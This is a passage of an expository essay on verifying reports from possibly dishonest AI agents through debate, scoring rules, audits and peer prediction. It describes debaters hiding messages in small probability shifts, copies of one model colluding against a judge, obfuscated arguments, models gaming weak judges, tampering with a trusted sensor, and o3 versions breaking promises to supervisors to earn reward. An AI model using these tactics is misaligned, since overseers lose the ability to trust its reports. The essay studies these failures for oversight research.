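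Majority votes don't solve the problem. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, which gives 5,000 answers. The agent can hide the faulty clause by misreporting three of the five answers about it, or 0.06 percent of the total. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one of those three, the company would have to check about 3,160 answers. Asking one person about every clause would take only 1,000. Majority votes protect against accidental errors, which are spread over many clauses, but a dishonest agent can put all its false answers on the faulty clause.

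A further difficulty is that an honest agent can fail the checks by mispredicting the judge. In the formal model, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and the reporter can consult the judge as often as it needs. In practice, an AI agent would have to predict most of the judge's answers, because the purpose is to save human work. An honest agent whose predictions are wrong 1 percent of the time would pass all 299 checks only 5 percent of the time. The company would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and the result would have to be robust to more errors than honest predictions contain.

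As with random samples, the number of judgments needed depends on which side has to prove its claim. Proving that every clause is sound can take a judgment on each one, but a reporter that knows of a faulty clause can prove it exists by pointing to it, so the judge has to read only that clause. An agent that wants the contract approved has no reason to point out a faulty clause, but a second agent that opposes the contract does.

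## Debate: letting a second reporter point to the error

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges which answer is right. The central idea is that each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, because it wins only if the other loses.

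### Cross-examination

Suppose the agent claims that its log contains an even number of yes entries. If the agent were the only reporter, the company would have to look up about a third of the million operations to verify this. In *cross-examination*, the agent writes out its whole calculation in simple steps that each combine two earlier values. A second AI, which also knows what happened, names one step that is wrong, and the company checks only that step.

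For example, a record of four operations might read yes, no, yes, yes. It contains three yeses, so the agent's claim that the number is even is false. The first step of the calculation compares entries 1 and 2 and gives 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. The second step does the same for entries 3 and 4, and the third does it for the results of the first two. The correct results are 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means "odd". To finish with 0, the agent has to falsify at least one step. If it writes 1, 1 and 0, the third step follows from the other two, but the second is wrong because entries 3 and 4 are both yes. The opponent names step 2. The company reads the agent's result for that step and the network records of operations 3 and 4, then rejects the claim.

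The same reasoning works for longer calculations. If the first inputs are the real records and every step follows from its inputs, the final result is right. A wrong result therefore requires at least one wrong step, which an honest opponent can name. An honest agent makes no wrong step, so a dishonest opponent has no real error to name.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge has to read, a measure they call *debate query complexity*. If the calculation has s steps, the number of a step takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads this number, the agent's result for that step, and the step's two inputs, which makes

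log₂ s + 3 bits.

Checking whether a million entries contain an even number of yeses takes 999,999 steps. Each step's number fits into 20 bits, so the company reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A calculation with eight steps per entry has fewer than 2^23 steps (about 8.4 million), so the company reads at most 23 + 3 = 26 bits. At most two of these bits come from the network records. For a calculation a thousand times as long, the company would read only ten more bits.

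If the judge needs a long calculation to reach a verdict from a debate's transcript, the agent can write out that calculation too, and the opponent can name a wrong step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits, can decide everything that debate can efficiently decide. That includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

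The judge can't read much less. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one according to the bits before it, can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places, and no other entry can affect the verdict. If the right answer depends on all of a million entries, the judge needs at least 20 bits. Choosing the places at random would save at most three bits. Nobody has shown that any efficiently solvable problem requires as many as log₂ n + 6 bits. Such a proof would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best proven bound of this kind is about 5n.

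These results measure only how much the judge reads. The debaters may have to write enormously long transcripts, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. The opponent must also know what happened, because with just the agent's log it could check only the arithmetic. So the company needs a second reporter with its own access to the operations, though it doesn't have to trust that reporter either.

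### Limited debaters and human judgment

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In this version, the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited power. Steps in the argument may also depend on human judgment. The debaters predict what people would say, and the judge asks real people only about a disputed step. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the judge would need a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument was.

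People often disagree, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and an AI reviews the literature. The AI must leave out studies with clear flaws, and for each one it leaves out, it states the probability that a person would find the study flawed, say 3/4. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed. The AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise the opponent wins.

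The number of judgments this takes depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the human answers. If changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the judge needs on the order of K² judgments. If K stays the same as arguments get longer, so does the number of judgments, but it can be huge. For K = 1, the paper's protocol tests the disputed probability to within about 1/600. An ordinary survey would need about 350,000 answers for that precision, and the paper's formula requires about 20 million. The paper's computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants, but the result is more useful for showing how the number of judgments grows than for estimating how many a debate would need.

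K is also large for a contract with 1,000 clauses that must all be correct. If each clause became slightly less likely to be right, the chance that the whole contract is right could fall by almost 1,000 times as much. K would be about 1,000 and K² about a million, so the company would do better to ask people about every clause. The version without disagreement avoids this problem, but only if people agree about each clause.

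Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that two models debate each other during training, with human raters settling the disputed steps. Once the models were in use, no person would take part in the debate, and the user would trust an answer unless the opponent objected. In both stages, the debaters must write arguments so complete that a person with enough time could check every step.

### Errors that neither side can find

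Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, so in the original proposal the debaters argue recursively. The agent divides its claim into a few smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The agent then divides that claim, and they repeat this until the judge can check the claim that remains. This keeps the debate short, but it lets the agent use an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know is flawed but in which neither can locate the flaw.

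*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example Beth Barnes described in 2020. Let x be the product of two very large prime numbers. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest agent claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If it picks the wrong range, the agent only has to defend a true claim. Arguments of this kind also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

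Doubly-efficient debate prevents the trick because the agent would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it can't do. *Prover-estimator debate* keeps the shorter, recursive format and makes the agent responsible for finding the error:

1. The agent, now called the prover, divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
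3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that subclaim until human judgment settles the last one.

The prover gains if later estimates or the final human judgment move in the direction it named, and loses if they move the other way. In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can give each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it will usually pick a range where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it splits that range into ten smaller ones and picks again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from its false claim.

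The estimator can use the same caution against a true argument. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, and the estimator gives each an independent 95 percent chance, the conclusion has only about a 60 percent chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if it can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated.

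Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong. If we choose that quarter at random, each favorable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all q of its steps to be right, making one random step false changes each step with probability 1/q and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is q, the worst possible value. A weighing of evidence can therefore be stable, but a proof or a contract usually isn't.

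An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Under the corrected guarantee, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate d levels deep. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 0.00024. The estimator's errors must be well below this amount to make honesty worthwhile, and the computing power it needs grows with the square of the required precision. It also grows eightfold with each additional subclaim, which is a problem because stable arguments tend to draw on many pieces of evidence.

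The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, but it is an average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt to the particular prover it faces. So a prover that lied about one question in a million would lose almost nothing. If a prover's only correct argument is unstable, the prover will lose on average, because the method can't distinguish that argument from a false one of the same form.

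### Opponents who keep quiet

Debate also fails if the opponent finds an error and doesn't mention it, because the company would then accept the false claim. Rewarding each debater when the other loses discourages this silence during training. But two copies of the same model might share some other goal, and could let each other's false claims pass in order to pursue it.

There is only indirect evidence on whether debaters would cooperate against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the incentives in debate training overrode misaligned behavior that the researchers had induced with prompts. Prompted behavior is probably easier to override than a goal the model acquired in training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed their debaters to hold a consistent position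 because they expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared one. Neither experiment gave the debaters an incentive to cooperate against the judge.

An opponent can also stay silent because it missed the error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second AI decide whether to agree with the first. It mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and rarely invented objections to right ones.

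### Reading tests with a hidden text

The best-known experiments used reading comprehension questions about long texts. Two debaters read the text and argued for different answers before a judge who couldn't see it. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked the quotations that matched it exactly. These verified quotations gave the judge a small amount of trusted text, which the debaters could select but not invent.

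The results improved as the experiments developed. According to Carro and colleagues, the first tests, in 2022, used short debates and did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 debate outperformed *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) notes in its summary of earlier work that by 2024 human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two answers.

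The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from delivering evidence rather than helping judges evaluate it. A company that can't investigate a million operations would value being given the evidence, but it shouldn't expect the same improvement when the judge already has all of it.

Judges in these tests also tended to do better when the debaters were more persuasive. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), using an AI judge that couldn't see the text. They wrote 35 prompts describing debating strategies. In each of 20 rounds, they kept the more successful half and had a model write variations on those. Debaters using one group of strategies competed to win, while debaters using another group worked in pairs to help the judge find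 the right answer.

The strategies that competed to win did at least as well on new questions, and the gap between their results on old and new questions was up to 13.94 percent smaller. In one set of runs, a strategy's competitive rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy. These experiments used between 3 and 100 questions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. However, in one run, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two rounds.

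### Disputed facts and stronger models

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges gave an initial answer, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. The debaters and advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Over 448 sessions, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In another 448 sessions, the single adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

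The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser opposed it, the judge kept that answer in 49 percent of sessions. Judges with mainstream views lost more than seven points of accuracy with a single adviser and gained about seven with debate. Skeptical judges gained from both, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

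Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but weaker AI judges had mixed results.

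| Experiment and judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | – |

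The human improvement in the second experiment is large, but it brought judges only a little above the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing. Combining several people's votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. The AI judges in the table were not told what to believe, and most could already answer correctly. A debate exposed them to a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

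The two studies seem to disagree about AI judges. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants, including their beliefs about COVID-19, reached 78.5 percent after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans. In the study by Carro and colleagues, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold a false belief fell from 13 percent to 8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20. Access to reference sources, which only Rahman's team gave the debaters, may explain part of the difference. The results also depend on how firmly a model follows an instruction to believe something, which is weak evidence of how easily a person changes their mind.

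Elasky and colleagues offer the most specific explanation for mixed results with AI judges. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The single adviser in the comparison defended its own answer, whereas the other two studies forced theirs to argue for something false.

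Debate raised the scores of three of the five judges by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights right and wrong answers equally, mostly because they rejected more wrong answers. The other two judges did not benefit. Their critics were no better than they were at recognizing wrong answers, and the judges often stopped doing their own checking once they had a critic. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent. With only five judge-critic pairs, the researchers couldn't separate these two causes or rule out a general difference in ability.

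The critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits the theory of cross-examination, in which the opponent helps by naming one error for the judge to check. Several rounds may still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Debate kept the judge accurate throughout and recovered 45 percent of the performance gap. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate compensated for this. The debaters in the experiments by Elasky's team, by contrast, never had a chance to learn a judge's weaknesses.

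Even with debate, training may teach models to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite another study from 2026 in which debaters learned to do so, although debate training also improved accuracy on mathematical problems.

### Judges who respond to style

People's judgments also have weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: it repeated an early impression, argued at greater length, used logical fallacies, or added jargon. The researchers sometimes assigned these styles to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the other side.

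The four manipulative styles shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, but the study was too small to show which of them worked. It used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the styles might have less effect on average. But a debater in training would also keep the tactics that sway its judge. Only 30 percent of the people who saw a manipulated debate could identify the side using the style, and those who could were less likely to agree with that side.

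Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the study used only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier.

A style that works for both sides weakens the connection between winning and being right, though it doesn't necessarily favor lies. Cross-examination leaves less room for style because the judge checks a single step, instead of weighing a whole case as the judges in this study had to. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. They may just have been better judges, but asking debaters to direct the judge to one checkable fact seems a sensible precaution.

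### Choosing among true arguments

A debater can influence the judge even if the verdict is correct and everything the debater says is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence that points that way. The opponent can't refute the evidence, and the debate isn't about what caused the damage.

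Holland and colleagues measured how much a debater can convey in this way in doubly-efficient debate. The debater has to state a probability at each step, but the judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can report every probability slightly too high to convey one message or slightly too low to convey another. In the case K = 1, a shift of just under 1/2,400 changes the debater's chance of winning by less than two percentage points. The information conveyed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, a debate of about 5.8 million steps at that shift could reveal most of a one-bit secret.

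Their partial remedy lets the opponent object to a consistent drift over many steps, even if no single step is wrong enough to dispute. With a window of 10,000 steps, the opponent could expose shifts of 1/15,000, and a debate would have to be about 40 times as long to convey the same information. But the judge would have to check 10,000 steps instead of one. A debater could probably still avoid detection by alternating high and low reports in a pattern that the intended reader knows, because the shifts would then average out.

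No such statistical check exists for the bridge. An official who used the debate to decide whom to prosecute would be relying on evidence that one debater had selected to influence that decision, on a question the other debater had no reason to contest.

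## Rewarding reports according to a trusted signal

In a debate, one AI's reward depends on another AI's objections. A company with a single agent can make the reward depend on a trusted signal instead. This can work even if the signal is far too weak to prove any report false, as long as lying lowers the agent's expected reward by more than the agent gains from the lie.

### Scoring rules

Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent leaked data last month. Its only trusted signal comes from a sensor that gives a positive reading in 51 percent of months with a leak and 49 percent of months without one. No reading can refute either answer. But the company can treat each answer as a forecast of the probability of a positive reading, 0.51 for "leak" and 0.49 for "no leak", and reward the agent for the forecast's accuracy.

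A *scoring rule* sets the reward for a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects more from reporting p than from reporting any other number. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (x − q)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 for a positive reading and 0 for a negative one. The forecaster expects

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

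The report affects only the last term, so misreporting reduces the agent's expected reward by (p − q)² per unit staked. An agent that leaked data and denies it loses 0.02², or 0.0004, per unit. If the lie is worth 1 to the agent, the company needs a stake of 2,500 to offset it.

Because the agent has only two possible answers, the sums at risk are smaller than the stake. With a stake of 2,500, the agent receives 1,899.75 if the reading agrees with its answer and 1,849.75 if it doesn't. The company can subtract 1,849.75 from both, which leaves a prize of 50 for agreement. An agent that leaked data then expects 25.50 for admitting it and 24.50 for denying it.

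The agent must report before it learns the signal's reading, or it could always give the report that matches. The probability of a positive reading must also depend on which log is true. If two logs imply the same probability, the agent earns the same reward for reporting either one.

In principle, rewards based on a one-bit signal can favor the truth among any number of possible logs, which no fixed one-bit check could do. But the stake needed to deter lying grows with the number of logs. If there are N possible logs, each must imply a different probability that the signal is 1, so at least two of these probabilities are within 1/(N − 1) of each other. Under the quadratic score, reporting the true log rather than the other one in that pair raises the expected score by at most 1/(N − 1)². A log of only twenty binary entries has about a million possible versions, so if the reporter gains 1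 by lying between the closest two, deterring that lie would take a stake of more than a trillion.

### Honesty at no extra cost

The agent in the example expects to earn 25.50 by being honest, whether or not it leaked data. The company can recover this by charging the agent 25.50 beforehand. On average, an honest agent then breaks even and the company pays nothing overall.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when a seller whose bidders know something about one another can reward reports this way and earn as much as if it knew what each bidder would pay. If the reporter's private information has finitely many possible states, a sufficient condition is *convex independence*. Each state gives a probability to each value of the signal, and no state's list of probabilities may be a weighted average of the other states'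 lists.

*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) summarizes the proof. If the signal's probabilities in one state are not a weighted average of its probabilities in the other states, there is a bet on the signal that, in expectation, breaks even in that state and loses money in every other. The company attaches this bet to the report of that state and enlarges it until the expected loss from lying exceeds the gain from lying.

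Suppose there are three states and three possible readings, and each state produces the matching reading 60 percent of the time and each of the other two 20 percent of the time. An agent that reports state 1 receives 1 if reading 1 appears and pays 1.50 otherwise. If the report is true, the agent expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.50 = 0. If it is false, the agent expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1.50 = −1. If each state produced the matching reading only 34 percent of the time and each of the others 33 percent, the same two expected payoffs would require a prize of 66 and a penalty of 34.

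The condition fails if the signal is a single bit that is positive with probability 20, 50 or 80 percent in the three states. The middle probability is the average of the other two, so any bet on the signal that breaks even at 50 percent and loses money at 20 percent makes money at 80 percent. A scoring rule could still make honesty the best choice in every state, but the agent would keep an expected profit in at least one of them.

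If the signal has at least as many values as there are states, convex independence holds for almost every set of probabilities. For a log of a million entries, such a signal would be as long as the log. A signal with three values can satisfy the condition for any number of states, because the states' lists of probabilities can lie on a curve such as a circle, but distinguishing neighboring states would then require enormous bets.

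A weaker signal can be enough if the company knows how much the reporter would gain from each lie. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a buyer who pays a seller with unknown costs and later sees a public signal related to those costs. It gives two conditions, either of which lets the buyer do as well as if it had known the costs. One is that the signal has at least as many dimensions as the seller's private information. With a finite list of seller types, this means at least as many signal values as types, none of them redundant. The other is that some value of the signal becomes more likely as the seller's type gets more expensive, and that its probability is a more concave function of the type than the cost is, meaning that the probability levels off faster.

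Suppose a contractor's cost is 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer repays whatever cost the contractor reports. An inspector later classifies the site as difficult with probability 20, 50 or 60 percent, respectively. If the contractor reports 2, the buyer adds 2.50 for a difficult site and deducts 2.50 otherwise. A contractor whose cost is 2 breaks even on this bet on average. A contractor whose cost is 1 gains 1 by reporting 2 but expects to lose 1.50 on the bet. A contractor whose cost is 3 expects to win 0.50 on the bet but is underpaid by 1. So neither wants to report 2, even though 50 percent is a weighted average of 20 and 60. If the probabilities were 20, 30 and 60 percent, any bet large enough to deter the contractor whose cost is 1 would attract the one whose cost is 3.

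### Agents that cannot afford to lose

All these bets require an honest agent to lose money sometimes. In the leak example, the bet that deters a lie worth 1 has a fee of 25.50, and an honest agent nets 24.50 in 51 percent of months and loses 25.50 in the rest. Under *limited liability*, an agent can lose only up to a fixed amount. If that limit is 10, the company has to shrink the bet and can deter only lies worth up to about 0.39, unless it pays the agent extra. A risk-averse agent would want compensation for taking the bet even when it breaks even on average.

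*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof by Robert that full extraction fails under either condition. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) adds budget constraints, collusion and competition to the possible reasons for failure. In *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design*, Danau and Vinella calculate how much an agent must be able to lose for the first-best outcome to remain possible. A more informative signal makes that outcome easier to achieve, so a better sensor can partly make up for an agent's lack of money.

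The company also has to know the probabilities. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) notes that critics consider it unrealistic for both sides to know them exactly. If the sensor's real chances of a positive reading were 53 and 51 percent instead of 51 and 49, the prize would favor answering "leak" every month. The method also can't separate two agents that expect the same signal but stand to gain different amounts from lying. Heifetz and Neeman's *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) showed that the usual claim that full extraction works in almost every case depends on which family of prior beliefs the theorist allows.

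### Random audits with penalties

If the signal is accurate but expensive, the company doesn't have to collect it every time. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor and a firm that alone knows how much its project earned. An audit reveals the earnings but costs money. The firm will choose the report with the smallest payment among those that never trigger an audit, so all of those reports must require the same payment. Under a fixed rule for audits, the best contract therefore requires a constant payment when earnings are high and an audit when they are low. This resembles debt, where a firm repays a fixed sum unless it goes bankrupt.

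Townsend then showed that random audits can be better for both sides. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 50, and the firm owes 60 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it keeps 40 either way. A firm that earned 100 and reports 50 keeps 90 if the investor doesn't audit. If the investor audits, finds the lie and takes everything, the firm keeps nothing. If the investor audits at least 5/9 of low reports, a lying firm keeps at most 4/9 of 90, or 40, on average, so it gains nothing by lying. The investor can skip up to 4/9 of the audits.

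The same condition applies to penalties after spot checks, where the probability of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain from lying. The penalty includes everything the agent loses by being caught rather than getting away with it, so in this example the gain is 50 and the penalty is 90.

If punishment has no limit, audits can become arbitrarily rare, as Townsend points out, although they can't stop altogether. In practice, limited liability restricts the penalty. Townsend also assumed perfect audits. If an audit sometimes condemns an honest agent, punishment deters lying only to the extent that lying raises the chance of being punished, and a huge penalty will occasionally fall on an agent that told the truth.

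Sometimes the only available punishment is to withhold what the agent wanted. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) derives the minimum audit rate for this case. If a report wins approval with probability d, and the least favorable report wins it with probability m, the verifier must audit the first report with probability at least 1 − m/d. If d is 80 percent and m is 20 percent, that minimum is 75 percent. If the least favorable report never wins approval, the verifier must audit every report it would otherwise approve. Random audits therefore save little work for a company that can refuse to use an agent but can't otherwise penalize it.

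In other models, payments and audit rates are chosen together or the audit budget is fixed, as the overview in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes.

### Other reports in place of the signal

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, works without a trusted signal by paying each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. If both observed the same events, what one saw is evidence of what the other will say. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states the main result, which is that if the reporters have the same prior beliefs, each does best by telling the truth as long as it expects the others to do so. But reporters can also do well by all giving the same uninformative answer.

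Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why this is hard to prevent. Students who grade one another's essays can agree by looking only at length or grammar, which takes less effort than judging the content. A mechanism that uses only the grades, without prior information about how they should be distributed, can't distinguish this agreement from agreement about content. Gao and colleagues prove that no such mechanism can guarantee that honest grading is the best outcome for the students.

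They recommend comparing some grades with a teaching assistant's and giving a constant reward for the rest. Suppose careful grading takes effort equivalent to 1 point of reward and raises a student's chance of giving the right grade, pass or fail, from 50 to 90 percent. If the assistant is always right and agreement earns 10 points, checking more than 25 percent of the grades makes careful work worthwhile.

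Suppose that when the assistant doesn't check a grade, students instead earn 10 for agreeing with another student. Two careful students agree 82 percent of the time, but two who grade by length always agree. The assistant would have to check about 48 percent of the grades before careful grading paid better than grading by length. Gao and colleagues prove that constant pay needs fewer trusted checks than every applicable peer prediction mechanism they knew of. A company with some access to the truth may therefore do better without peer prediction.

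### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models. Several models answer a question. A separate and often much smaller model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read earns

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

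The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. If reading one model's answer quadruples the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer, the first answer scores log 4, or about 1.39.

Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of the original Llama model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

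Peer prediction also detected deception by models more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas direct judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and earns a lower score.

The scores are much less reliable for individual answers. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same question, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter direct judge. Across mathematics topics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 across humanities topics and −0.56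 across general knowledge topics.

The theory behind the method covers a model that lies alone, not a group that lies together. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. A model then generally lowered its own score by switching to deception, even if most of the others were already deceptive, but results were mixed on whether three deceptive models outscored the one honest model.

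This weakness is serious for a company that asks several copies of one agent about the same log. As in debate, the copies may share a goal, and they could tell the same lie without communicating. Occasionally comparing their reports with network records would give them a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on what the other copies say.

### Whether rewards bind an AI

The theory assumes the agent wants the reward and can work out how to get it. In training, however, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to make some behavior more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. A larger stake doesn't make up for a weak signal in training, because it increases the random variation in rewards as much as the average difference. With the sensor from the leak example, training would have to score thousands of honest and dishonest answers before the two-point difference could be distinguished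 from chance.

Some models do learn to act on their beliefs about what earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 percent if it believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

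Rewards can therefore strongly influence a model's honesty, but in this experiment they also led the model to act against what it believed its developers wanted. A trusted signal would make such a model honest only if the model believed the signal determined its reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this to training a hungry dog. Food works only if the dog thinks obeying is the best way to get it, so it doesn't work when the trainer can't see the dog or when there is other food nearby.

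Large rewards also give the agent more reason to tamper with the signal. In the leak example, lying was worth only 1. Once the company offers a prize of 50 for agreement, an agent that controls the sensor can lie and collect the prize every time, which is worth 25.50 more than being honest.

After training, there may be no grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* distinguishes models that want a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to achieve something else later. A model of the first kind may have learned nothing about how to behave when nobody is grading it. A model of the second kind, as Højmark and colleagues point out, has no reason to keep pleasing graders that can no longer affect what it cares about. The experiments with o3 don't distinguish between the two kinds. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that outsiders might offer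 rewards to a model of this general type, since such models often take little to satisfy.

The company could keep checking reports after training and use the results to train the agent further. Whether this deters lying depends on which rewards the agent cares about. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes a model that wants reward only for its current training episode from one that also wants reward for other models with the same weights. If the network records arrive a month after the agent hands over its log, a penalty for the agent's successors would matter only to the second kind of model.

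## When an AI is trained on what its overseer can see

When people train AI models on human judgments, the training signal comes from a person looking at a screen, and the AI's actions produce much of what appears there. What the person sees is a trusted signal only if the AI can't change it without also changing the facts.

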